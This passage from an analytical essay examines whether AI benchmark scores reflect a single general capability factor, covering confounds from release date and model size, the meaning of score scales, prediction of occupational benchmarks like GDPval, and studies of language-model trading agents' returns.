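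Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with no leaked questions, and checking whether its scores correlate with the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for the models. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmarks. A developer could run a more direct test by training copies of one model, each on a different domain, and measuring how much each copy improves in the other domains.

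### How time alone creates a factor

Two skills with nothing in common will correlate if both improve every year. Suppose a model's score on each skill is the average for its release date plus a deviation, and the deviations on the two skills are independent. If the release-date averages have a standard deviation of 3 points and the deviations have a standard deviation of 1 point, each skill has a variance of 3² + 1² = 10. Release dates account for 9 of that 10 and affect both skills equally, so the skills correlate at 9/10, or 0.9. Among models released on the same day, only the independent deviations vary, so the correlation is zero.

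With twelve such skills, the first component would explain 91% of the variance, more than the nearly 80% that Ruan and colleagues found in real models. Yet knowing that a model beats its contemporaries on eleven of the skills would not help predict whether it beats them on the twelfth.

The effect nearly disappears only among models released very close together. If both skills rise by 3 points a year and models are released evenly over about three and a half years, time contributes the spread assumed above. The two skills would still correlate at 0.43 among models released within a single year, and at about 0.04 among those released within three months.

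Real data show some of this effect. Epoch AI says it partly explains why METR's time horizons and FrontierMath correlate highly with other benchmarks.

Krakauer analyzed published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. On his five main benchmarks, release date alone explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. Only 19 models had scores on all five, and among them the first component explained 90% of the variance. After he subtracted a linear time trend from each benchmark, the first component still explained 77% of the remaining variance, and the mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.71. That correlation would have been close to zero if time were the whole explanation.

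Zhu made a similar adjustment for date on newer models, which lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. He stresses that this adjustment removed some real progress, because later models have better data, algorithms and post-training.

### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer also claims that the general factor rose and then fell as developers specialised. On the five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. On a set of four benchmarks with scores for later models, its share fell to 64% among models released after September 2024. He says all laboratories first scaled up the same approach, then diverged into reasoning models, tool use and code-specific training.

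The last figure comes from four models, too few for parallel analysis, and Krakauer calls it descriptive. No second factor passed in any of the groups large enough to test.

He considers the earlier fall, from 92% to 77%, to be real divergence, because models within one period are too close in age for time to matter. But the first period lasted 13 months, and scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by an average of 34 percentage points a year. Some of the 92% may therefore reflect models' improvement over time.

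A narrower range of ability among the models could also have caused the fall, as in the example of the buyer who considers only similar models. With five tests, halving the spread of general capability would lower the first component's share from 92% to 75%, even if no model specialised. The range may well have narrowed, because the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, leaving the models less room to differ on the easier tests.

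Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations turned negative once he removed the first component. Seven of the ten pairs were negative, with a mean of −0.24, which he reads as trade-offs hidden beneath the general factor. But arithmetic makes such a result almost inevitable. When the first component weights all tests about equally, removing it leaves each model with remainders that add up to roughly zero, so a model above its own average on one test must be below it on others. For five remainders with equal variance and a sum of zero,

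5 + 20*r* = 0,

because the sum's variance consists of 5 variances and 20 covariances. The mean correlation *r* is therefore −0.25, even if the remainders come from pure noise.

MATH stayed positively correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with the programming benchmark HumanEval (0.53). Krakauer interprets the first pair as reasoning and the second as execution. But the first pair is also roughly the harder one, and tests of similar difficulty can correlate simply because the same models score near the maximum on both.

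### How much of the factor is size?

Even if benchmark scores correlate among models released at around the same time, that doesn't show that the factor is a single underlying ability. For example, a developer may release a flagship and a cheap small model on the same day, and the flagship will usually do better at almost everything.

Kearns examined how size affects the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes parsing logical formulas and detecting sarcasm. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the logarithm of the model's parameter count, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. Removing its effect lowered the mean correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue by a fifth.

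Kearns's own figures suggest that he goes too far in describing the dominant factor in such data as a proxy for size. In his ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share, but size explained only 47% of the differences between models on that factor. He also predicted scores on each task in turn, fitting to the 80% of models with the lowest scores on it and testing on the rest. The mean squared error was 3.56 using size alone and 1.47 using five principal components of the other tasks, so those tasks evidently carry a lot of information that parameter count does not.

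Either explanation could still account for what remains after controlling for model size. Parameter count doesn't capture the quantity or quality of training data, and a developer who takes more care with data may improve many separate skills at once. The models are also less independent than their number suggests, because their leaderboard contains only 64 distinct architectures.

In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size, the dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors hold 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. It also disappears in a version that ignores size and only transforms the scores with the inverse of an S-curve, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale. The shares there are 41%, 37% and 14%, so adding size isn't what removes the dominant factor. Whether these data have one dominant factor or two large ones therefore depends partly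 on how far apart we consider scores of 90% and 95% to be.

### What does a ten-point rise mean?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability works like the Celsius scale, where a ten-degree rise is the same increase in temperature wherever it starts. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If he is right, a ten-point rise in an index implies no fixed rise in anything else.

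His argument has two steps, the first of which concerns the distance between scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 in the Epoch index, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it. These distances depend on Epoch's choice of a logistic curve. Lewis notes that in Ho and colleagues' comparison, a straight line cut off at the top and bottom fitted practically as well. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the data would determine only the order of the models.

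Even a perfect measure of how well models answer mathematics questions may not rise in proportion to their ability to do mathematics, let alone their usefulness. Lewis suggests that only the last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter for an autopilot, whereas a system that rarely made scientific breakthroughs could still be transformative.

On a logistic curve, the effect of a fixed gain in capability depends on where the model starts. On a task with a slope of 1, one additional unit of capability can raise the success rate from 2% to 5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 98.2% to 99.3%. The last increase removes more than 60% of the failures, although it adds only 1.1 percentage points to the success rate.

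The same progress can also look very different on different scales. The Epoch index has risen in a roughly straight line, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that update would have added more than all earlier AI research combined. On a logarithmic scale, it amounts to 1.3 doublings.

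Lewis's more serious worry is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Benchmark designers choose tasks that distinguish between current models, and many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, just as developers introduced reasoning models. He estimates that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The index may therefore have shifted towards the skills new models are best at, which could account for part of its apparent acceleration in 2024. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, because benchmarks could have become steeper while the index still measured progress correctly. If he is right, the general factor depends on test designers' choices as well as developers' choices.

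Epoch AI claims only that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. For each benchmark, it also publishes a curve that converts an index value into an expected score.

Those curves point to the best reply to Lewis, which is that a forecaster needs only a stable, measured relationship between the index and the outcome, not equal steps. If someone stretched the upper half of the index, the conversion curve would change shape to match, and predictions within the observed range would stay the same. Ranking needs even less, because it depends only on the order of the models. Lewis accepts that this order mostly survives and that people can often tell a large gap from a small one. He also finds that the Epoch index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the same models, so the choice of curve has little effect on the overall pattern.

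The reply is weaker beyond the observed range. Two curves that fit today's models equally well may give very different forecasts for a model 20 points higher, and the benchmark data give no basis for choosing between them. Researchers also have to measure a conversion again if new benchmarks change what raises a model's score on the index. Lewis himself regards economic measures as the least bad summary of AI progress, because people care about income and unemployment whatever capability turns out to be.

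## Does the general factor predict scores on a domain's own tests?

Leaderboards now list tests of professional work next to academic ones, so researchers can check whether a general score predicts results on the professional tests. It usually does when the models differ widely in capability. It is a weaker predictor among models of similar capability, and for some skills it hardly predicts results at all.

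### A leaderboard with four tests of paid work

The most direct evidence comes from Zhu, who captured the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. He kept the 421 with enough scores, but his main findings come from the 96 of those that had results on all twelve benchmarks in his analysis.

Four of the twelve are what he calls economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work. The best known is GDPval. Wan and colleagues write that OpenAI built it from 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, with material from people in those jobs. The occupations are mostly knowledge work in large sectors of the US economy, and a model has to deliver a finished product, such as a legal brief. The leaderboard reports the results as an Elo rating, which rises when judges prefer a model's work to that of other models.

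Terminal-Bench v2.1 gives a model tasks to complete at the command line. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, a model serves a simulated user using software tools and passes if the database ends up in a state that company policy allows. The other eight benchmarks cover science questions, broad knowledge, physics problems, coding, long documents and instruction following.

Zhu fixed four hypotheses before the analysis:

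- The first factor accounts for more than half of the variance that the benchmarks share.
- Release date explains at least 30% of the variance in that factor, and adjusting for date lowers the factor's share by at least 15 percentage points.
- After date adjustment, the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own.
- Several factors predict an economic benchmark better than a single general index does.

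His file records show that he saved the plan 59 minutes before he captured the data. This is weaker evidence than a public registration, because he deposited the plan only afterwards. He also lists several departures from the plan. For example, it called for one row per model, but he used one per configuration.

### One large factor, and no separate economic one

The results clearly supported the first hypothesis. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and parallel analysis retained no second factor. Zhu calculated this share from a three-factor solution, because the only factor in a one-factor solution accounts for all of the shared variance by definition.

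The 74.5% figure is probably too low an estimate of how much of the shared variance one number can capture. The first principal component has an eigenvalue of 9.53, and the three factors together account for 10.45, so one number could capture roughly 90%. Zhu's variants, which used one row per model or calculated the correlations differently, gave between 90% and 95%. The 74.5% seems to depend on how his estimation method chooses the first of the three factors.

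Release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor. Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point threshold for a fall. The threshold matters little, though, because the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. These 96 configurations therefore can't show whether any of the factor's dominance comes from time, or how much. With one row per model, the fall was 24.1 points.

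The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. They correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another, and parallel analysis again retained only one factor after date adjustment. In an exploratory three-factor solution, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor (0.50 to 1.01), but so did a harder set of command-line tasks (0.82) and a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers (0.69). If this factor is real, it reflects agentic work and reliability as much as economic value.

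### Predicting one benchmark from the other eleven

The fourth hypothesis comes closest to what a buyer or forecaster would want to know. To test it on GDPval, Zhu removes that benchmark from the table and divides the 96 configurations into five groups. He fits a prediction formula on four groups, using only the other eleven benchmarks, and predicts GDPval scores for the fifth. He repeats this for each group, re-estimating the factors each time without the configurations he is predicting, then compares the predictions with the actual scores. He follows the same procedure for the other three economic benchmarks.

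Averaged over the four economic benchmarks, the best prediction method for each set of inputs gave these results:

| Inputs | Variance explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| First factor alone | 11% | 0.95 |
| Three factors | 81% | 0.43 |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 80% | 0.44 |

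The plain average, a simple general index, explains about 77% of the variance. It predicts much better than release date and model size do, so it reflects more than the tendency of newer and larger models to score higher.

The apparent contradiction in the first factor's 11% probably comes from how Zhu computed the factor scores. His three factors correlate with each other, and his prediction formula largely removes what they have in common, which is general capability. The average is therefore the better guide to how a general score performs in this test.

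For a buyer who considers only similar models, the 77% figure is too optimistic. If those models' general capability varied half as much as in Zhu's sample and nothing else changed, the index would explain only 46% of the variance in economic scores. Zhu did not repeat the prediction test within a single release window. Each of his five groups mixes release dates, so he also did not test whether data from older models can predict newer models' scores. Ruan and colleagues did test this for agentic tasks.

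Zhu's test also makes prediction easier by leaving the other economic benchmarks among the inputs. When GDPval is the target, the average still includes Terminal-Bench v2.1 and both τ benchmarks. It also includes the harder command-line tasks, which his original plan classed as economic. Removing all four economic benchmarks from the inputs would show how well academic tests predict professional ones, but he acknowledges that he did not try this. The strong correlations between the two groups suggest that the predictions would still be good.

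A formula that predicts scores well on average can still be badly wrong about a particular model. Zhu's best formula for GDPval explained 88% of the variance in scores, but it underestimated Grok 4.3 in its non-reasoning setting by more than a standard deviation. It overestimated several other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick.

### Is there anything that one index misses?

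Using three factors instead of the average raised the explained variance from 77% to 81%. Squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), a reduction that is unlikely to be due to chance in which configurations were sampled. Error fell on all four economic benchmarks, although the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

These figures come from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. A second linear method gave almost the same gain. With two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups through a series of splits, the three factors predicted worse than the average did on every economic benchmark. Zhu points out that the tree methods fit the data less well to begin with and had only 96 configurations to learn from. They may also have done worse because a tree splits on one factor score at a time, while a linear formula can add the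 three scores together and so recover general capability. The reversal is therefore not strong evidence against the gain, but an improvement of four percentage points that depends on the method is not enough to base a purchase on.

Zhu found no economic factor in his structural test, but in his predictive test several factors worked better than one. These results are compatible because a second factor must be much larger to pass the structural test. Parallel analysis required an eigenvalue above 1.57 to retain a second factor in the unadjusted scores. The twelve eigenvalues add up to 12 and the first was 9.53, so the second needed to be almost two-thirds of the remainder. It was 0.91, close to the value for the built-in difference between mathematics and language tests in the earlier example. A predictive test can detect differences of this size because they only have to reduce the error.

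The three factors also improved prediction of the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average (0.048), so the gain was not specific to professional work. A single index evidently leaves out some differences between models, but these data do not show that those differences reflect a separate ability to do paid work.

Zhu turns the two tests into a protocol for people who build new benchmarks. In the structural step, they adjust all scores for release date, fit a factor model and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. In the predictive step, they remove the new benchmark and check whether several factors predict its scores better than the average does. Zhu interprets passing both steps as a sign that the benchmark adds something new to the collection, and passing neither as a sign that it only measures general progress again. If a benchmark passes only the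 predictive step, as the economic benchmarks did, he takes it to share some finer structure with the existing tests.

Zhu acknowledges that the predictive step works only if the collection already contains related tests. It might fail for political persuasion. If no existing benchmark measured anything similar, neither the average nor the factors would predict persuasion scores, and the new test would fail the step because it was so different from the others. Its designers would have to compare its scores with an outcome outside the leaderboard.

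### Would a test of the occupation itself do better?

Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce, and reviewing a model's output on one task took 109 minutes on average. They built cheaper tests for 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations, with 50 questions each. A language model, playing a worker with a particular employer and job title, wrote questions that such a worker might ask a chatbot. Producing all the questions cost less than $1,000. Another language model judged each tested model's answers against o3-mini's.

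The comparison covered ten models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The rank correlation between an occupation's cheap test and its GDPval scores averaged 0.67 across occupations. With so few models, a correlation of 0.67 for any one occupation has a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over occupations reduces this uncertainty less than one might expect, because the same ten models appear in all of them.

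In most comparisons, the occupation tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as generic benchmarks did. But Wan and colleagues compared them with one generic benchmark at a time, and a combination of many benchmarks usually predicts better than any one of them. Their result shows that a test of the right occupation can be more useful than a test of, say, science questions, but not that adding it would improve on predictions made from a capability index.

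Their other results point towards a strong general factor. They also built benchmarks for 143 work activities from real chatbot queries, and most ranked the models in a similar order. The top model led by a statistically clear margin on 37 of these benchmarks, and on 35 of them it was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. General capability might explain this, but the judge could also have given that model's style high scores whatever the task. The models differed greatly at advising and instructing people but only slightly at keeping records, so a higher general score may bring little benefit in work like record-keeping.

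### Skills that a general index hardly tracks

A test that appears to cover one domain can include skills that relate to general capability in very different ways. In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, form alliances and fight. The models read reports from 475 simulated worlds but did not play. They forecast quantities and events, inferred hidden facts about each world, and predicted the effects of changes to it, such as destroying a city.

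Li and colleagues correlated each skill with version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in three settings, one of which limited the model to what a single civilisation could see. The index predicted forecasting skill well, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.92 for quantities and 0.75 to 0.86 for events. The correlations were much lower for inferring the world's hidden rules, at 0.15 to 0.31, and for judging the civilisations' personalities, such as how aggressive each one was, at −0.03 to 0.11.

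With eleven models, a correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.7, so the index may be more useful for these skills than it appears. The personality result is particularly weak evidence. A statistical method with privileged information about the civilisations' behaviour ordered only 59% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The models scored between 50% and 56% in the main setting, and differences that small are mostly noise.

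The hidden rules are more informative, because the reports contained enough evidence to infer them. No model got more than 50% right in the main setting. GPT-5.6 Sol got 50% unaided and 70% when Li and colleagues gave it a manual on the game, calculation tools and a more careful procedure. With this help, its score on the whole benchmark rose from 28 to 51, while the best unaided model, Claude Opus 5, scored 29. For these models, such help improved scores far more than a few extra points of general capability did.

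Li and colleagues argue that their composite score tracks forecasting ability in particular, not just general capability. The score correlates strongly with leaderboards where models predict real events that have not yet happened. But when they compared it with a general capability index on the same models, the general index correlated more closely with three of the four leaderboards (0.96 to 0.99, against 0.86 to 0.95). The general index correlated less closely with the fourth, where only three models could be compared. The other comparisons have four or five models each, too few to establish which score is better. Still, they weaken the assumption that a test designed for forecasting must predict forecasting results better than a general one.

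### Finance-trained models and finance questions

In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that general models did best overall on finance questions and models trained for finance did worst, with reasoning models in between. They tested five models of each kind on 2,020 questions in English and Chinese, in the style of professional exams for financial analysts and accountants. In some questions, they removed a premise needed to justify a single answer, such as which accounting standard applies.

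The finance models may have scored lower because they were small rather than because they were specialised. Four of the five had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, while the general group included GPT-5.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max. DianJin-R1-32B, a larger model trained on financial reasoning, appears in the reasoning group. It scored 88.3% on the English questions with missing premises, close to the best result of 89.6%, and outscored the general-purpose GPT-OSS-20B on all four sets of questions. To isolate the effect of finance training, researchers would have to compare a finance model with the same model before that training.

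The results support the narrower conclusion that specializing in finance is a poor substitute for general capability when the finance model is much weaker. But a higher general score did not guarantee a better result. On the English questions with missing premises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the much newer GPT-5.2 by ten percentage points. On some topics, the test did not separate the general models. For example, all five scored 81.82% on the original economics questions, and Dai and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached a common ceiling.

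### What a finance test leaves out

Exam questions supply all or most of the facts, whereas an analyst has to find them. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this with 928 research questions. One asks whether the software company Dayforce overstated its adjusted operating profit, if capitalised software development costs are treated as a real expense. The answer is yes, by $90.1 million. To earn full marks, a model must also find the right filing and year, identify management's adjustments and calculate the result correctly.

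The best of ten systems earned 58.8% of the available points. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished within 0.3 points of each other, but each did best on different kinds of work. None had the top score on more than 38% of the questions. Choosing a model separately for each type of task and source improved the score by 7.6% over always using the best one. A single index can't guide that choice because it ranks the same model first for every task. The ranking within this benchmark also depends on the scoring. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more correct final answers than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash but earned fewer points for its working.

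Wang and colleagues note that the benchmark tests models on analysts' work without any client interaction, so a model can't ask what a client meant. An adviser who received one of RealFin's incomplete questions could ask for the missing premise. The models also could use only public sources, mostly about US-listed companies, while many analysts use proprietary databases.

Wang and colleagues warn that the rankings may change with a different interface. Their results make this plausible, because most of the difference between models arose before the calculation, when the models had to find the right sources and apply the right definitions. When models did this perfectly, most of them calculated about equally well. The leading models may therefore lose much of the advantage they had in the test if a bank connects models to its own clean database.

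Authors submitted a question only if their company's research agent and at least one other leading system had failed it, so the scores don't measure how often systems succeed at ordinary work. Every question also needed an answer on which finance experts would agree, which ruled out matters of opinion. But investors trade largely because they disagree about what a company is worth, and their returns depend on being right when others are wrong.

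## Does a higher general score bring better results or more influence in finance?

Trading skill differs from influence on markets. Investors have skill if they earn more than the usual return for the risks they took. They have influence if their actions change prices or other people's savings. A bad trader with ten billion dollars can have far more influence than a brilliant one with ten thousand. Researchers have mostly tested AI models for skill, and these tests need little more than a simulated account and a price feed.

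### General scores and trading returns

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 language models simulated portfolios and let them trade at live prices for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model received prices, news summaries and a record of its holdings, then set the share of its money in each asset. One portfolio could hold 15 large US stocks and cash. The other could hold contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract's price roughly equals the probability that traders assign to an event, such as a US recession in 2025.

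Yu and colleagues measured general ability with each model's LMArena score, which is based on people's votes for the answer they prefer from two models. This score is an imperfect stand-in for the general capability factor because voters can reward a pleasant style as well as a correct answer. The rank correlation between the score and returns was 0.054 in US stocks and −0.38 on Polymarket. Yu and colleagues conclude that high general capability does not imply strong financial performance.

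That is a fair summary of their sample, but 21 models leave a lot open. A correlation *r* from *n* models has an approximate 95% interval of

tanh(artanh *r* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3)).

For stocks, the interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.5, and for Polymarket from about −0.7 to +0.1. So the data don't rule out a moderate positive link in stocks, and they don't show that better chatbots do worse on prediction markets. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the models as independent, but many come from the same few developers.

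Models' results in one market were also a poor guide to their results in the other. GPT-4.1 earned the most in stocks (6.25%) but lost 34% on Polymarket, where only four of the 21 models made a profit. Across all models, there was almost no correlation between the two markets in Sharpe ratio (average return above a risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of that return). If trading skill were a stable trait of a model, we would expect at least some correlation.

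Yu and colleagues also replayed each model's decisions several days late to test whether timing mattered. On Polymarket, the delay cost about 2%. In stocks, decisions that were two days old did 0.03% better than fresh ones, so the stock portfolios may have reflected little skill for any score to predict. The simulation also ignored trading costs, which would have lowered the most active models' returns.

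### How noise hides a correlation

Returns over a few months depend heavily on luck, and luck pulls an observed correlation towards zero. Psychologists call this attenuation. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that reflects lasting differences between models rather than chance, and

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of returns).

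Wang (2026) measured this luck in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* by running the same models through the same markets several times, changing only the random seed. Two runs of one model in one period, usually about a year long, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If the luck is normally distributed, the random seed alone gives a single run a standard deviation of about 4.6 points.

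Suppose that the models' true trading abilities differ with a standard deviation of 2 points a year, which would be a lot among professional fund managers. The reliability of one run's return is then 2²/(2² + 4.6²), or 0.16. If general scores have a reliability of 0.9 and their true correlation with trading ability is 0.5, the expected correlation is

0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.16) = 0.19.

A researcher would need about 215 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. LiveTradeBench had 21 and ran for 50 days rather than a year.

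Running each model ten times would raise the reliability to about 0.65 and the expected correlation to 0.38. But repeated runs only average out luck that varies from run to run. If chip stocks rise that year, a model that tends to buy chip makers will do well in all ten runs. Testing whether that habit is a good one would require data from more years or more markets.

Attenuation could make a real link look like zero, but that isn't evidence that the link exists. Attenuation also can't turn a positive correlation into a negative one, so it doesn't explain the Polymarket result, which may be due to the small sample.

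### Where the agents' returns came from

Better evidence comes from asking what the returns consist of. A portfolio of stocks rises with the market whether or not its manager knows anything. Finance researchers therefore regress the portfolio's return above cash, *r*, on the returns of broad strategies that anyone could follow:

*r*ₜ = *α* + *β*₁(market)ₜ + *β*₂(size)ₜ + *β*₃(growth)ₜ + *β*₄(momentum)ₜ + *e*ₜ.

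The *β*s measure how strongly the portfolio moved with the whole market, small companies, growth companies and stocks with high recent returns. Alpha (*α*) is the return beyond these exposures and the usual measure of skill at picking stocks.

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, applies this method to 91 runs of six models in three periods: the rising market of 2026 up to 11 November, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The models chose among 56 large US stocks every five trading days and paid realistic trading costs. Some runs hid the company names and the dates. The models could see each headline only after its publication time, and their orders went through at the next morning's opening price.

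None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This means little for a single run, because the typical standard error was 7.2 points a year, so only an alpha of around 14 points would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which includes almost no positive values. In the median run, exposure to the market and to the other three strategies accounted for 78% of the return.

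He also compared each purchase or sale with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same sector on the same day. A run without any skill would land at the 50th percentile on average, and the models landed at the 54th. In 2026, a mechanical rule that follows price trends returned 19.0%, and SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks 500 large US companies, returned 12.1%. Over the same period, no model averaged more than 8.1% in the runs with hidden names.

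One of the six models, Llama 3.2 3B, is far smaller than the commercial models, so comparing its returns with theirs gives a rough check on whether general capability matters. With names hidden, Llama lost 0.6% in 2026 while GPT-5.6 Luna gained 7.8%. But Llama also lost less than Luna in 2022 (1.6% against 3.7%) and gained more in 2020 (10.6% against 0.9%). Llama usually bought one stock and kept it, so these differences reflect how much each model invested, and in what, more than its judgement.

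This is a preprint by a single author who lists no affiliation, but the code and recorded runs are public, so others can recompute the scores. Most of the models were mid-size, none was its developer's largest, and none had tools, long memory or private data. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a frontier model could do with the support of a bank's research department.

Studies of other markets found similar results. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested models on large Chinese stocks and found that exposure to the market and to investment styles explained most of the models' returns. One model's skill at selecting stocks was close to zero, and the others' was measurably negative. In *LiveOption* (2026), which covers options trading, typical returns were negative on every task, and only one difference in results remained statistically significant after correcting for the number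 of comparisons.

*CLQT* (2026) scored portfolio-managing systems on returns and on five finance-related capabilities. The system with the highest capability score finished in the middle on returns, and the apparent winner by Sharpe ratio ranked first because of just 5 of 26 rounds. The study concludes that ranking the systems would be premature, so the capability leader's middling returns don't show that capability is useless.

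### Why better reading earns so little

There is some evidence that a more capable tool for reading financial news produces better forecasts. Wang scored the tone of headlines with a finance word list and with GPT-5.6 Luna. The word list's scores had a rank correlation of 0.005 with the next day's returns, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation for the model's scores was 0.021, small but statistically significant. Trading on the model's scores would have required replacing 82% of the top-ranked stocks every day, and a cost of 0.027% on each purchase and sale would have eliminated the gain.

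Profiting from reading the news is probably hardest with large US companies, because so many others read the same headlines. In the first hour after news about earnings or forecasts, prices of the ten most covered stocks moved by 0.40% more than SPY in the direction of the news. Any further movement was too small to distinguish from zero. Wang cites a study by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which GPT's scores of headlines predicted later price movements, especially for small companies, so the advantage may be larger for companies that fewer people follow.

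Returns depend on being right when others are wrong, so progress in general capability doesn't necessarily raise them. If every investor upgrades to next year's model, prices may become more accurate without giving anyone an advantage. A model's lead over its rivals should therefore matter more for trading than its absolute score.

Tests on historical data can also create a link between general scores and returns that would not hold in live trading. Wang asked models how particular stocks had moved in 2022, without giving them any data. The rank correlation between their answers and the actual moves was 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for Llama. If more capable models remember more, they could have an unfair advantage in tests on years covered by their training data. In this case, though, memory did not help GPT-5.6 Luna, whose forecasts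 did not improve when it saw the real company names.

Careless dating of news can also inflate measured returns. A simple rule of buying a stock after good company news and betting against it after bad news earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date. It lost 0.07% per trade when he used the minute of publication, because many headlines had come out after the market closed. A model that reads news well would presumably gain more from this dating error than one that reads it badly.

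### Does the model matter less than the system around it?

A trading agent consists of a language model and the software that feeds it information, divides up the work and limits what it can do. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of the two. They combined four agent designs with five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4, in their Agent Market Arena and had them trade Tesla, the biotechnology company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ethereum in August and September 2025. They report that changing the design altered returns far more than changing the model.

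Their table of results supports that claim less than it seems to. One of the designs, HedgeFundAgent, has the same results under all five models to two decimal places: −29.15% on Tesla, 23.70% on BioMarin, −9.09% on Bitcoin and 39.66% on Ethereum. Qian and colleagues attribute its robustness to the way it combines signals from many sub-agents. Combining signals would reduce the differences between models, but it would be surprising if it removed them completely. Either the model has no effect on this design's decisions, or something went wrong in running or reporting it.

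Without HedgeFundAgent, the results are mixed. The table below shows the gap between the best and worst average return among the three remaining designs and among the five models.

| Asset | Gap between designs (points) | Gap between models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 32 | 18 |
| BioMarin | 9 | 11 |
| Bitcoin | 5 | 10 |
| Ethereum | 12 | 7 |

The trading covered four assets over two months, so much of this is luck. No combination beat buying and holding on Tesla, which rose 46.88%, although Qian and colleagues state that the agents consistently beat that strategy.

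*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the surrounding system matters. It analyses two platforms on which the authors' own company runs trading agents for the public. On the first, users funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency, and the same model, Qwen3-235B, traded for all of them over 21 days. The median account lost about half its money, while 16.2% finished in profit. A capability index can't explain any of the differences between accounts' results, since every account had the same model.

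On the second platform, where most accounts held simulated money, users set their agent's risk appetite with a slider. Each step on the slider raised leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it, by 0.425. The agents also saw a list of the three assets that had gained most. The third asset attracted 1.75 times as many purchases as the fourth, which was not shown, although the two were otherwise alike, so the designer's decision to list only three assets changed what the agents bought.

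Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 real trading situations with several frontier models and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions. This is closer to the comparison a buyer needs than Agent Market Arena is, because each model faced the same situations. But it applies only to short-term cryptocurrency trading, where there may be little that any model could predict.

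Wang's experiments with prompts suggest that the models are useful for carrying out instructions. When he told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share of its portfolio in stocks fell by 30 percentage points on average, and it fell in all six comparisons. None of the rules he tried in these comparisons improved its choice of stocks. A model that follows instructions this reliably may be valuable to someone who already has a good strategy, and general capability may well help a model follow instructions, but the profit would come from the strategy.

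### Influence without skill

An AI system can move markets or change household wealth without any alpha. Its effect on prices depends on how much capital it controls and whether it may place orders itself or only recommend them. Wang's simulation charges large orders for pushing up the price, using the rule

price effect = daily volatility × √(order size / average daily volume).

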